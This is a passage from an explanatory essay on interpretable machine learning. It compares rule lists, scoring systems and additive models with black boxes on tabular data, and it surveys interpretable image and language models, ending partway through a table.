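CORELS also recognises when different orders of the same rules lead to equivalent lists, and it stores intermediate results so that it doesn't repeat calculations. According to Rudin, it found the best list for data from Broward County, Florida, and proved that it was the best, in under a minute. These are the same kind of records that ProPublica used to study COMPAS. The whole model is:

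| | Condition | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| If | aged 18–20 and male | arrest within two years |
| otherwise, if | aged 21–23 with two or three prior offences | arrest within two years |
| otherwise, if | more than three prior offences | arrest within two years |
| otherwise | | no arrest |

Rudin compares it with COMPAS as follows, except that the table includes the company's own count of inputs.

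| | COMPAS | CORELS list |
|---|---|---|
| Workings | secret | the three rules above |
| Information used | over 130 factors according to Rudin, six inputs according to the company | age, prior offences and, optionally, sex |
| Price | paid licence | free |
| Error rates in Broward County | similar | similar |

The two models may still make mistakes about different people, as the points table and the debt rule did. The comparison also covers only one county, so a court elsewhere would have to repeat it with local data.

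Anyone who reads the list can find things to object to. It predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even if he has no prior offences, and treats a woman with the same record differently. A 19-year-old woman with two prior offences gets a prediction of no arrest. If she commits no offences over the next two years, the prediction changes to arrest when she turns 21. A court might decide that these are good reasons not to use the model.

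### Points tables from RiskSLIM

Rule lists give a yes or a no, but judges and doctors often want a degree of risk. RiskSLIM (Risk-Supersparse-Linear-Integer-Models) produces points tables of the kind the bank used for Ben, which researchers call *scoring systems*. It chooses whole numbers b₁, b₂, … between −10 and 10 to minimise

(1/n) × Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ × scoreᵢ)) + λ × (number of features with non-zero points)

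Here scoreᵢ is the person's total, including a constant, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't. The logarithm is the usual loss for logistic regression, which is small when the score is far from zero with the same sign as yᵢ and large when it is far from zero with the opposite sign. The program therefore learns to estimate risk, in addition to sorting people into two groups.

Rudin shows a table that RiskSLIM produced for the risk of arrest within three years of release:

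| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18–24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

The model subtracts 1 from the total points and applies the sigmoid function to get the risk. For example, a 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them for breaking a local ordinance, has 2 points and a risk of σ(2 − 1) = 73.1%. The risk stays the same if a clerk enters two arrests instead of three, but it drops to 50% if the clerk enters only one, and the prisoner or the prosecutor can see which entry caused the drop.

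Making such a table by rounding the coefficients of an ordinary logistic regression can go badly wrong. If three features each have a coefficient of 0.4, all three round to zero, even though together they would have added 1.2 to the score. Doctors have built hundreds of medical scoring systems by hand, and one of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding variables before he used RiskSLIM.

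RiskSLIM makes the search manageable by replacing the curved loss with flat pieces. The loss is shaped like a bowl, and flat planes touching it from below form a rough bowl whose lowest point a computer can find quickly. If the points at that spot are all whole numbers, the program adds another plane there to tighten the fit. If one of them is, say, 2.5, it splits the problem into tables with at most 2 points for that feature and tables with at least 3. Because the rough bowl never rises above the real one, the program can also calculate a limit on how much better any undiscovered table could be. Rudin writes that such methods can solve problems with any number of cases and a moderate number of features within minutes.

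### Curves from explainable boosting machines

An *explainable boosting machine* is a more flexible additive model that gives each feature a curve instead of a few points. The program starts with one feature, such as debt, fits a very small decision tree to it, and adds a fraction of the result to the score. It then fits another small tree to the remaining errors using only the next feature, and cycles through all the features many times. Because each tree uses a single feature, the program can add up all the debt trees at the end and plot them as one curve. The model can also include terms for chosen pairs of features.

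A black box made of boosted trees also adds up many small trees, but each tree may mix several features, so nobody can combine them into a separate curve for each feature. With an explainable boosting machine, the bank can give Ben a list of contributions that add up to his score. These contributions come from the model's own calculation, unlike the figures from SHAP.

An explainable boosting machine for FICO's data is not sparse. It could have 23 curves, plus any pairwise terms, and Ben could not work out his score without a computer. Rudin and colleagues show a sparser additive model for the same data that uses only 11 features. The FastSparse algorithm found it in 3.15 seconds.

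### Listing all the good models

CORELS and RiskSLIM each return a single model. When experts look at it, they often notice something they want to change, which requires another search. Rudin and colleagues call this the "interaction bottleneck". They propose computing the whole Rashomon set once and letting people browse it. TreeFARMS does this for small decision trees, and other programs do something similar for additive models and scoring systems.

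In one example based on the COMPAS data, an interactive display lets users look through the 1,365 best small trees. If a court doesn't want a model that uses defendants' sex, a simple loop can remove every tree that does. The list would also show which defendants get the same prediction from all the good trees. A judge could be more cautious about a prediction that depends on which tree the court chose. Finding the whole set takes much more computing than finding one best model, but Rudin and colleagues report that it usually takes minutes for problems of reasonable size.

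### What the search costs in computing time

Researchers have proved that these search problems are hard in the worst case. With every known method, computing time grows explosively on some data sets as the number of features rises. CORELS and RiskSLIM are fast on data sets where their shortcuts rule out most of the candidates.

The broadest recent measurements come from Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, who ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 real data sets. They gave every job one processor core and no graphics card, and allowed up to 300 seconds for the final training of each model. For yes-or-no outcomes, the order from slowest to fastest was roughly as follows:

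| Method | What it builds | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| IGANN | additive model with curves from small neural networks | longest |
| GOSDT | smallest accurate decision tree | about 100 times as long as an ordinary tree |
| Explainable boosting machine, logistic regression | curves, or one coefficient per feature | intermediate |
| Nearest neighbours, ordinary decision tree, naive Bayes | comparison with past cases, a tree, or simple probabilities | shortest |

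GOSDT searches for the best small tree using the same kind of objective as CORELS. Its trees were much smaller than ordinary ones and predicted almost as well. Billa and colleagues call the extra training time an "interpretability tax". The name is a little misleading. The study shows that small trees take longer to find than large ones, but all 16 of its methods were interpretable, so it doesn't show that interpretable models take longer to train than black boxes. A graphics card would have helped IGANN.

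The extra computing time can also be small in absolute terms. GOSDT took 8.1 seconds to find the seven-leaf tree for FICO's data, and recent versions save time by using a black box to guide the search. But analysts usually have to repeat the search with different settings, and Billa and colleagues allowed up to an hour and 40 minutes for each round of tuning.

Rudin replies that computing costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes decision. This is convincing for searches of this length, but less so when there are too many features for the search to finish. The bank can still use the best model found so far, but if that model predicts badly, the bank won't know whether a better one exists.

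## How much accuracy is given up on tabular data?

A bank that replaces its neural network with a points table or a set of curves may lose some accuracy. In the FICO contest, the loss ranged from zero for Duke's model to about two percentage points for IBM's two rules. Researchers have since compared interpretable models with black boxes on many other data sets. Their conclusions seem to conflict, but much of the conflict comes from differences in what each study compared.

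### What is in dispute

People who say that there is "no trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability may mean any of three things:

- *A trade-off is not inevitable.* The result on the FICO data is enough to support this.
- *There is no trade-off on average.* To show this, researchers need a representative collection of problems, and they have to say which interpretable models and which black boxes they mean.
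- *There is no trade-off in this case.* This is what a bank or a court needs to know, and it can only find out by testing both kinds of model on its own data.

Rudin calls the trade-off a myth, meaning that it is not inevitable. She also claims more broadly that complex and simple classifiers often show no significant difference once an analyst has prepared data with meaningful features. They could often perform equally well and still differ on average. If black boxes tied with interpretable models on seven problems out of ten and won by five points on the other three, the interpretable models would be 1.5 points less accurate on average.

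With unlimited data and computing power, black boxes would be at least as accurate as the best interpretable model, because interpretable models are a subset of all possible models. With only a few thousand cases, though, a flexible method also fits chance patterns in the training data, and the limits on an interpretable model's form can then make it more accurate.

### The DARPA chart and the power grid

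Rudin objects that DARPA's chart of falling accuracy had no data behind it. She also points out that anyone can produce such a curve by removing parts of a complex model until its accuracy drops. That curve would measure only damaged versions of the complex model, so it wouldn't show that a well-designed interpretable model predicts worse.

She also objects to the experiment the chart seems to depict, applying one algorithm after another to a fixed data set. Analysts normally study the first results, correct the data and start again. If they can read the model, they may find more to correct, and the interpretable model may end up more accurate.

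Rudin's evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York's power grid. The data included free-text trouble tickets, accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s, and reports from a new manhole inspection programme. On a fixed version of these data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. She reports that interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to significant improvements, and that the team's most accurate models were sparse.

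Rudin gives no figure for the improvement, and her argument supports inspecting a model during development more than using it for the final decision. Once the engineers have corrected the cable records, they can train a black box on them too, just as the black boxes in the FICO comparison benefited from Duke's step features. Rudin sees a role for black boxes at this stage, to find out how much accuracy is possible. But if they are only 1% ahead on the corrected data, few organisations would have a good reason to use one for the final decision.

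### Simple formulas on older data

Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argued that much of the apparent progress in prediction would vanish in practice. He took ten data sets at random and looked up the lowest error rate that anyone had published for each. He compared it with the error rate of linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s that separates groups by weighted sums of the features. To put the two on a common scale, he calculated

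(m₀ − m_L) / (m₀ − m_T)

Here m₀ is the error rate from always predicting the most common class, m_L is the linear method's error rate, and m_T is the lowest published error rate. The result is the share of the achievable improvement that the linear method delivers. The table shows seven of the ten data sets.

| Data set | Always the most common class | Linear method | Best published method | Share of improvement |
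|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 56.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 100% |
| Breast cancer | 34.5% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 96% |
| Votes in Congress | 38.6% | 4.6% | 2.7% | 95% |
| Diabetes | 35.0% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 85% |
| Image segments | 76.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 91% |
| Satellite images | 75.8% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 89% |
| Vehicle outlines | 75.0% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 88% |

The last column makes the linear method look better than it was. On the image segments it achieved 91% of the improvement but still made nearly six times as many errors as the best method, as a colleague pointed out to Hand. It made about seven more mistakes per 100 cases on each of the last three data sets, which all consist of measurements taken from pictures, and between zero and about two more on the three medical ones. This pattern fits Rudin's condition that the features should be meaningful in themselves. The gaps may be slightly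 overstated, because the lowest of many published error rates is partly due to luck.

Hand's explanation for the success of simple methods is that features overlap. Suppose that each feature has a correlation of τ with the outcome and ρ with every other feature. A linear formula with d features then explains this share of the variation in the outcome:

d × τ² / (1 + (d − 1) × ρ)

If both correlations are 0.5, one feature explains 25% of the variance in the outcome, two explain 33%, three explain 37.5% and four explain 40%. Adding more such features never raises the share above 50%, because the later ones mostly repeat information the earlier ones provide. For example, the age of a borrower's oldest account and the average age of all her accounts provide much of the same information.

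The exact weights often matter little for the same reason. If four features on the same scale all correlate at 0.8 with each other, any score that gives them non-negative weights has a correlation of at least (1 + 3 × 0.8)/4 = 0.85 with their plain average. This helps explain why a table of small whole numbers can predict nearly as well as a formula with finely adjusted weights.

Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, replied that new methods can be oversold and still be important progress. Hand, in *Rejoinder*, agreed that there had been substantial advances. He also accepted Friedman's example of a program that reads postcodes, where future cases resemble current ones and a small difference in error rates is likely to last. His doubts were about problems such as lending, where people and economic conditions change.

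### Additive models against boosted trees

Both interpretable and black-box methods have improved since 2006. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used methods on 20 tabular data sets. They searched for good settings for each method, using 68,500 training runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" for tabular data. That rules out the idea that only black boxes can be highly accurate, though they could still be slightly more accurate on average.

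*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compares several additive models with XGBoost on 24 data sets. XGBoost predicted better than a plain additive model on 12 of the 14 data sets with a numerical outcome, such as the number of bicycles rented in an hour, but on only 5 of the 10 with a yes-or-no outcome. Most high-stakes predictions are yes-or-no, such as whether a borrower will default or a parolee will reoffend. However, every method was run with fixed settings, and XGBoost might have gained more from tuning than the additive models.

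The same paper introduces CALM, an interpretable model that can have more than one curve for a feature. A bank's model could have one curve for debt among people who have missed a payment and another for everyone else. The program first trains a black box to find where such splits are useful, then fits the curves to the original data, so the black box plays no part in the final prediction. With up to two conditions per curve, CALM did at least as well as XGBoost on 6 of the 10 yes-or-no data sets and 3 of the 14 numerical ones. The paper counts two models as equal if their difference is smaller than the typical variation between test rounds, so CALM may have been slightly less accurate in some of these ties.

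The researchers also varied the number of conditions. For the data sets on which XGBoost had a lead, they measured how much of that lead CALM recovered. The last column gives the number of interactions between features that a reader has to follow.

| Conditions allowed per curve | Lead recovered, numerical outcomes | Lead recovered, yes-or-no outcomes | Interactions to read, numerical outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
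| 1 | 17% | 17% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 37% | 31% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 49% | 41% | 9.6 |

All the figures are medians. A graph of them would be a version of DARPA's chart with real data and units on both axes, and its line would slope the same way as DARPA's. There is a trade-off on these data sets, but readers can see how much accuracy each additional interaction adds.

*It's Just Not That Simple*, by Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, tested the trade-off in public policy by judging models on how well people could work with them rather than on their form. According to the abstract, reproduced by appliedAI (2022), the study found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. It also found that the interpretable models were no easier to explain than the black boxes, so it only partly supports Rudin.

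The evidence on recidivism is more favourable to Rudin, who cites studies in which interpretable and standard machine-learning methods were about equally accurate across many types of crime and many definitions of reoffending. These studies are better evidence than the finding that three rules from CORELS are about as accurate as COMPAS. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so a model can match its accuracy and still be less accurate than a modern black box could be with the same records.

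### The strongest black boxes

The black boxes in most of these comparisons are no longer the best available. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up a public ranking that they intend to keep updating. They examined 1,053 data sets from earlier studies and kept 51, because many of the others were duplicates, had errors or licence problems, or did not represent a real prediction task. Thirty of the 51 have yes-or-no outcomes, according to *Position* (2026). The first version ranked 16 methods, including the explainable boosting machine.

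After tuning, two neural networks (TabM and RealMLP) and two kinds of boosted trees (LightGBM and CatBoost) took the top four places on the main leaderboard, and the explainable boosting machine ranked lower. The leaders succeeded partly through *ensembling*, which combines the predictions of many versions of a method with different settings. The researchers tried up to 201 settings per method and usually trained each on eight different portions of the data, so one prediction can depend on hundreds of models. Additive models can be combined without becoming opaque. If the bank averages the scores of ten additive models, it can also average their ten curves for debt into one.

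On smaller data sets, a pretrained model called TabPFNv2 came first by a large margin. Ordinary methods train from scratch on each data set, whereas TabPFNv2 is a large neural network trained in advance on a great many artificial data sets. A bank gives the network its past loans along with a new application, and the network predicts the outcome without further training. Each prediction depends on both the pretrained network and the whole table of past borrowers, so nobody can write down a separate formula for this bank's loans. Ben would have even less to inspect than with the bank's own neural network.

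TabPFNv2 accepts up to 10,000 training cases and 500 features, and 33 of the 51 data sets were within its limits. FICO's data would be too, with a tenth of the 10,459 applications held back for testing. Many hospitals and courts have data sets of this size. The finding that interpretable models matched the best black boxes in 2018 therefore needs checking against newer black boxes such as TabPFNv2.

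A bank can't use the TabArena ranking to work out how much accuracy it would give up, because the ranking uses Elo ratings, a system from chess. A lead of 400 points means that one method is expected to beat another on 10 of 11 data sets, but the rating is the same whether it wins each time by 0.1 or by 0.001. The benchmark also leaves out the two situations in which Rudin and Hand expect simple models to catch up, which are when an analyst constructs new features from the data and when patterns in the data change over time. Some members of the TabArena team helped to develop methods in the ranking, including RealMLP and TabPFNv2, and one is affiliated with a company that builds pretrained tabular models.

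### What a gap of 0.017 means

Selbæk and Hammer report an average AUC of 0.917 for the black boxes and 0.900 for the additive model. Out of 1,000 random pairs of one person who defaults and one who repays, the black boxes would put 17 more in the right order than the additive model.

Lenders judge applicants one at a time rather than in pairs, so AUCs are easier to interpret when converted into decisions. Suppose the scores of defaulters and repayers each follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the lender sets its cut-off to refuse 10% of the people who would have repaid. A model with an AUC of 0.917 then refuses about 75% of the defaulters, and one with 0.900 refuses about 70%. The table applies the same calculation to a large lender and to a hospital that screens for a rare disease.

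| | Lender | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a year | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Defaults, or patients with the disease | 9,000 | 20 |
| Caught with an AUC of 0.917 | about 6,760 | 15 |
| Caught with an AUC of 0.900 | about 6,320 | 14 |

The lender would avoid about 440 more bad loans. If it loses $5,000 on each, it would save $2.2 million a year. The hospital would find one more patient, which may matter more than the lender's money if the disease is fatal and treatable.

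But the two organisations may be unable to tell which model is better. If the lender tests both on the same 1,000 loans, 90 of which defaulted, the standard error of the difference in AUC is about 0.014, assuming the two AUC estimates have a correlation of 0.8. A gap of 0.017 could easily be chance. With 10,000 loans, the standard error falls to about 0.004 and the gap is clear. The hospital's 20 cases give a standard error of 0.029, and even ten years of records would leave some doubt. The hospital therefore has more at stake in each case but is less able to find out whether the black box is better.

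A more complex model's advantage in accuracy can disappear before anyone can use it. Hand had records of 92,258 people who took out two-year personal loans from a British bank between 1993 and 1997. He trained a decision tree and a linear formula on 2,500 of the earliest customers and tested both on later ones. The tree did better at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. The bank had to wait two years to learn who would repay, so it could not have built either model until about the time the lead began to fade. Hand's explanation is that broad patterns, which both models capture, tend to last longer than the fine details that only the tree captures.

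This example comes from one bank, and the more complicated model was a tree, which people can follow if it is small. It therefore supports simple models over complicated ones more clearly than interpretable models over black boxes. Sparse models also have a weakness when conditions change, because it is hard to avoid relying heavily on single variables in a model with three rules. Hand quotes another statistician, Bruce Hoadley, who advises against making any variable dominant because its relationship with the outcome may change.

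Lenders also have problems with their test data that changing the model wouldn't fix. They never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid, so they can only test a model on people whom an earlier model accepted. They also choose what counts as a default, and Hand notes that a lender that uses three months of arrears might find four months more useful if the economy changed. Either problem could shift a model's measured accuracy by more than the gap between a good additive model and a black box.

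### Why the studies disagree

Results depend heavily on the interpretable model chosen. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, tested logistic regression, decision trees and XGBoost on the same seven data sets, using the macro F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights rare and common classes equally.

| Data set | Cases | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
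| Credit risk | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |
| Spam | 4,601 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 |
| Hand gestures | 9,873 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |
| Bank customers who leave | 10,000 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Income above a threshold | 48,842 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Forest type | 581,012 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |

The reported loss depends on which interpretable models a researcher tries. On the forest data, it is 0.47 with logistic regression alone and 0.10 if a tree is also tried, although a tree that does well on half a million cases may have too many leaves for anyone to follow. On the credit data, logistic regression beats the tree and is only 0.015 behind XGBoost. Analysts can't know in advance which to use, and Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking of interpretable methods for yes-or-no outcomes.

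Studies also differ in what they count as interpretable. Elhadri and colleagues propose a neural network that scores between 0.634 and 0.955 on these data sets and comes close to XGBoost on most of them. They call it fully interpretable because it adds up learned features and a program describes each feature with a short rule. But the program finds the rules after training, each rule covers only some of the cases that activate its feature, and a single credit decision involves about 19 features. The rules are post-hoc explanations of parts of the network, so this result is weak evidence about the accuracy of models whose whole calculation people can follow.

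A sparse model with only three features might still be hard to understand if those features are opaque. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, address this by picking the ten most useful features and keeping the five that people rated easiest to understand. They report that classification performance remained high on two data sets, one about customers who switch telephone companies and one about smoking.

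Feature preparation can nearly close the accuracy gap between simple models and black boxes. XGBoost was 1.0 percentage point more accurate than logistic regression on FICO's original features, but only 0.1 points more accurate on Duke's step features. Boosted trees find useful thresholds themselves, whereas logistic regression needs someone to supply them. Comparisons therefore tend to favour black boxes when every method gets the raw columns, and simple models when people have spent months working on the features.

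The size of the data set matters because flexible methods need many cases to distinguish subtle patterns from chance. This used to be a good reason to expect simple models to be about as accurate as flexible ones on small data sets. TabPFN weakens that reason because it is a neural network that learned common patterns in pretraining, so it does not have to learn them all from a bank's few thousand loans.

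Interactions between features are the clearest reason a black box might be more accurate than a transparent model. The CALM paper uses three small made-up problems with known answers. The table shows the share of the outcome's variation that each kind of additive model reproduced.

| How the outcome arises | One curve per feature | With terms for pairs of features | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature's curve changes shape with the sign of a second | 0.731 | 0.979 | 0.991 |
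| One feature's curve changes shape with the signs of two others | 0.476 | 0.711 | 0.990 |
| Two features multiply each other's effect | 0.531 | 0.972 | 0.958 |

These problems were designed to show such differences, so the results don't indicate how much accuracy is lost on real data. They do show that a plain additive model can fail badly while another model that people can still inspect does well. An analyst who tried only the plain model would wrongly conclude that the problem needs a black box.

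Molnar and colleagues recommend comparing models of increasing complexity, with additive models as a step between linear formulas and black boxes. The bank could start with its points table, then allow curves, then add terms for pairs of features, and finally train a black box, measuring the accuracy each time. If accuracy rises when it adds a term that combines missed payments and new jobs, the bank can keep that term and show it to Ben. If accuracy rises only with the black box, the bank knows roughly how much accuracy it would lose by using a model that Ben can check.

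## Does the argument carry over to images and language models?

The columns in a bank's table, such as debt and age, already mean something. A hospital that wants a computer to read mammograms has only pixels, and a bank that wants one to read applicants' letters has only words. In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, her written statement for the US Senate's AI forum, Rudin accepts that this difference matters. She writes that computer vision, speech recognition and language generation benefit from "ultra-complex" models. Her proposed ban on black boxes applies to tabular data with uncertain outcomes.

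She draws the line there because an image classifier should be able to tell, more than 99% of the time, whether a photograph contains a chair, but no model can predict that accurately whether a released prisoner will commit a crime. This fits the earlier argument about noise, because when data contain little noise, a simple model's extra mistakes are fully visible.

However, the form of the data doesn't determine how certain the outcome is. A mammogram is an image, but whether the woman will develop cancer within five years is uncertain, so noise could help simple models there too.

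Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, argue that the order of the features matters in images and text but not in tables. Swapping two columns of a loan table loses no information, so a model that treats each column separately may miss little. Rearranging the pixels of a picture or the words of a sentence destroys it, so a decision tree, which looks at one feature at a time, does badly on both.

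One way around the problem is to have people interpret the raw data. Rudin's lab worked with neurologists on 2HELPS2B, a points table for the risk of seizures in critically ill patients. Neurologists identify certain signs in recordings of the patient's brain activity, and the table is used to add up the points for those signs. Rudin writes that no black box built from "this patient data" could be more accurate. If she means the signs that neurologists had already identified, a network trained on the raw recordings might still be more accurate.

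### Prototype networks

Some image networks show part of their own calculation. Rudin's example for the senators is ProtoPNet, a network that identifies birds by comparing them with birds it has seen before. It works as follows:

1. The first layers describe each patch of the photograph with a list of numbers.
2. The network compares these lists with its *prototypes*, which are similar lists that it learned in training. Each prototype belongs to a patch of a real training photograph, so people can look at it. The closer the match, the higher the similarity score.
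3. The network multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results for each species, and picks the species with the highest total.

The scores below are made up.

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured sparrow, head | 4.0 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Clay-coloured sparrow, wing | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Chipping sparrow, head | 3.5 | 1.1 | 3.85 |
| Chipping sparrow, wing | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

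The clay-coloured sparrow scores 7.3 against 5.85, and a birdwatcher can see that the head accounts for most of the difference. This is more informative than a saliency map, which can look the same for two different labels. The network also uses these same additions to choose its label.

But the network compares lists of numbers, not pictures. A birdwatcher who sees two heads side by side may assume the network matched their stripes, when it matched their colour or the blurred leaves behind them. The prototype shows which patches the network scored as similar, but not in what respect. A radiologist reading a mammogram might see two lumps with the same ragged edge, while the score depends on the grain that a certain scanner leaves in its images. Researchers can test for this by changing one property at a time, such as the colour of the head, and checking whether the score falls. Ben doesn't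 need an experiment like this, because he can read what affects the score directly from his points table.

Rudin told the senators that interpretable networks are as accurate as black boxes in computer vision. She has also said that vision benefits from ultra-complex models. The two claims are compatible because ProtoPNet is itself a deep network. Its last step is about as simple as the bank's points table, but the layers that produce the similarity scores are as hard to follow as those of any other network. An "interpretable" vision model is therefore less transparent than an interpretable loan model.

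There is also less evidence that interpretable models match the accuracy of black boxes on images than on tables. The Senate statement contains no accuracy figures for image models. In HealthExec's interview *Prominent tech scholar*, Rudin says that her lab's interpretable networks for mammography are as accurate as black boxes, and concludes that such networks could replace black boxes in any clinical field that uses images. She may well be right about mammography, but results from one kind of image are limited support for a claim about all of them. Her lab has also built interpretable networks for other raw medical data, such as brain signals from critically ill patients and heart signals from wearable devices, according to SPIE's *Beyond the black box* (2024).

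### Concept bottlenecks

A *concept bottleneck model* makes a network do what the neurologists do for 2HELPS2B. One part of the network rates the image on a list of concepts people have chosen, and a second part predicts the outcome from those ratings alone. In the original design, the second part is a weighted sum.

Suppose such a model rates a chest X-ray 0.9 for fluid around the lungs and 0.2 for an enlarged heart, with weights of 2 and 1. The total is 2 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 2.0. A doctor who looks at the image and sees no fluid can set the fluid rating to zero, which lowers the total to 0.2. She can see how much the total depended on that rating without knowing how the network arrived at it.

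People have to label the training images for every concept as well as for the outcome, and any information the listed concepts don't cover is lost. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, write that building explanations into a model this way makes the explanations more faithful, but that the added constraints may reduce the model's accuracy.

The ratings can also carry information unrelated to their labels, which researchers call *concept leakage*. This could happen with the word "portable", which the X-ray network learned to spot. If the word made a concept bottleneck model more accurate, training could raise the model's "enlarged heart" rating from 0.20 to 0.25 whenever the word appeared. The sum would still be the model's true calculation, but the label would be wrong because the rating would partly reflect whether the patient was too ill to leave the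 ward. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a remedy from the original design, which is to train the two parts separately and give the second part the correct concept labels. Training then no longer rewards the first part for putting extra information in its ratings, but the model loses whatever accuracy that information would have added.

### Why language models are harder

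A language model predicts the next piece of text (a *token*, usually a word or part of one). In another interview, Gulan's *Opening the Black Box*, Rudin calls language the toughest frontier. She says researchers know how to interpret models for images and for signals over time, but don't even have a definition of interpretability for systems like ChatGPT. She compares such a system to a smoothie, in which nobody can tell where any ingredient went.

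Part of this problem is called *superposition*. A network has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several unrelated ones, and an analyst usually can't say what a single neuron is for. Seet and colleagues regard superposition as an expected result of training highly connected networks.

Even without an agreed definition, we can ask whether an account of a language model shows the actual computation, as Rudin and Radin asked of loan models. Researchers have tried to meet that test by building models that are easier to interpret and by analysing finished ones. Many users instead rely on the reasoning the model writes out.

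### Language models built to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. Their sparsest models kept only about one weight in 1,000, so researchers had few connections to trace for each neuron.

They then chose 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model (a *circuit*) that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

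The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One signal marks the place where the quotation opened. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where the model uses it. When the researchers removed the circuits and kept the rest of the model, performance on the tasks collapsed.

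A second circuit helps the model close nested lists with the right number of brackets. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the text so far. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting an error that nobody had yet seen is strong evidence that the circuit is the model's actual computation, at least for this task.

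Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. They write that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also worked out three circuits by hand, each of which took a researcher about a day. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), reports that it remains hard to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

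Most of the non-zero weights also remain unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. Another language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight mattered, such as "after a verb of speaking". To pass, a rule had to apply to no more than half of the text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied also had to undo at least 75% of the damage from removing it, while restoring it everywhere else could undo no more than 25%. On fresh text, about 15% of the non-zero weights in Gao and colleagues' model had rules that reliably passed, compared with about 10% in another sparse model and 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training clearly helps, but a rule for when a weight matters doesn't fully explain what the weight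 does.

Newer designs cost less to train but reveal less of the model's inner workings. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) let only a small number of active features through at certain points in each layer. The rest of that layer has to work with those features, so an analyst who studies them knows that the model uses them. The layers in between are still ordinary and hard to read. The model has 1.3 billion parameters and cost an estimated 8 to 14 times as much to train as an ordinary one of similar ability. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that making the network moderately wider can make up for the ability lost to extreme sparsity in its own design, which suggests that the cost may fall further.

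The largest of these models is Steerling-8B, with about eight billion parameters. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced it in February as the first interpretable model that can trace every token it produces to its input, to concepts people understand and to its training data. It extends the concept bottleneck to language. A large network reads the text, and a concept layer then splits the network's result into three parts before the model chooses a token:

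score of a token = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

The labelled concepts, such as "Mediterranean cuisine", come from a library of more than 33,000. The model also has about three times as many unlabelled concepts, which it learned without human descriptions. The sum is exact, so a user can see how much any labelled concept added to a word's score. The developers report that the concept layer accounts for an average of 87.6% of the total size of the contributions.

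That figure counts labelled and unlabelled concepts together. If the labelled concepts contribute 2 points to a word, the unlabelled ones 5 and the remainder 1, the concept layer's share is 7/8, or 87.5%, but only a quarter of the total comes from labelled concepts. The later version uses up to 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts for each prediction. The labels are also imperfect. A language model rated how well each label fits the words its concept favours, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. The developers explain that the system looks up training passages similar to its output, but they don't claim that those passages caused the output.

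Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, against 48.2 to 67.3 for six open models of similar size. It beat the two weakest only because it scored much higher on school arithmetic problems. Without that benchmark, it would have averaged 52.9, against their 54.0 and 54.6. The other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the concept layer may not be what held Steerling-8B back. To isolate the layer's effect, the developers trained smaller models with and without it, and found that the loss in performance did not grow with scale. They note that the layer's fixed size handicapped the smallest models, which makes the trend look steeper than it probably is. They also tried removing the remainder, so that every prediction would pass entirely through concepts, but put it back because the model lost too much ability.

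| Design | What people can follow | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
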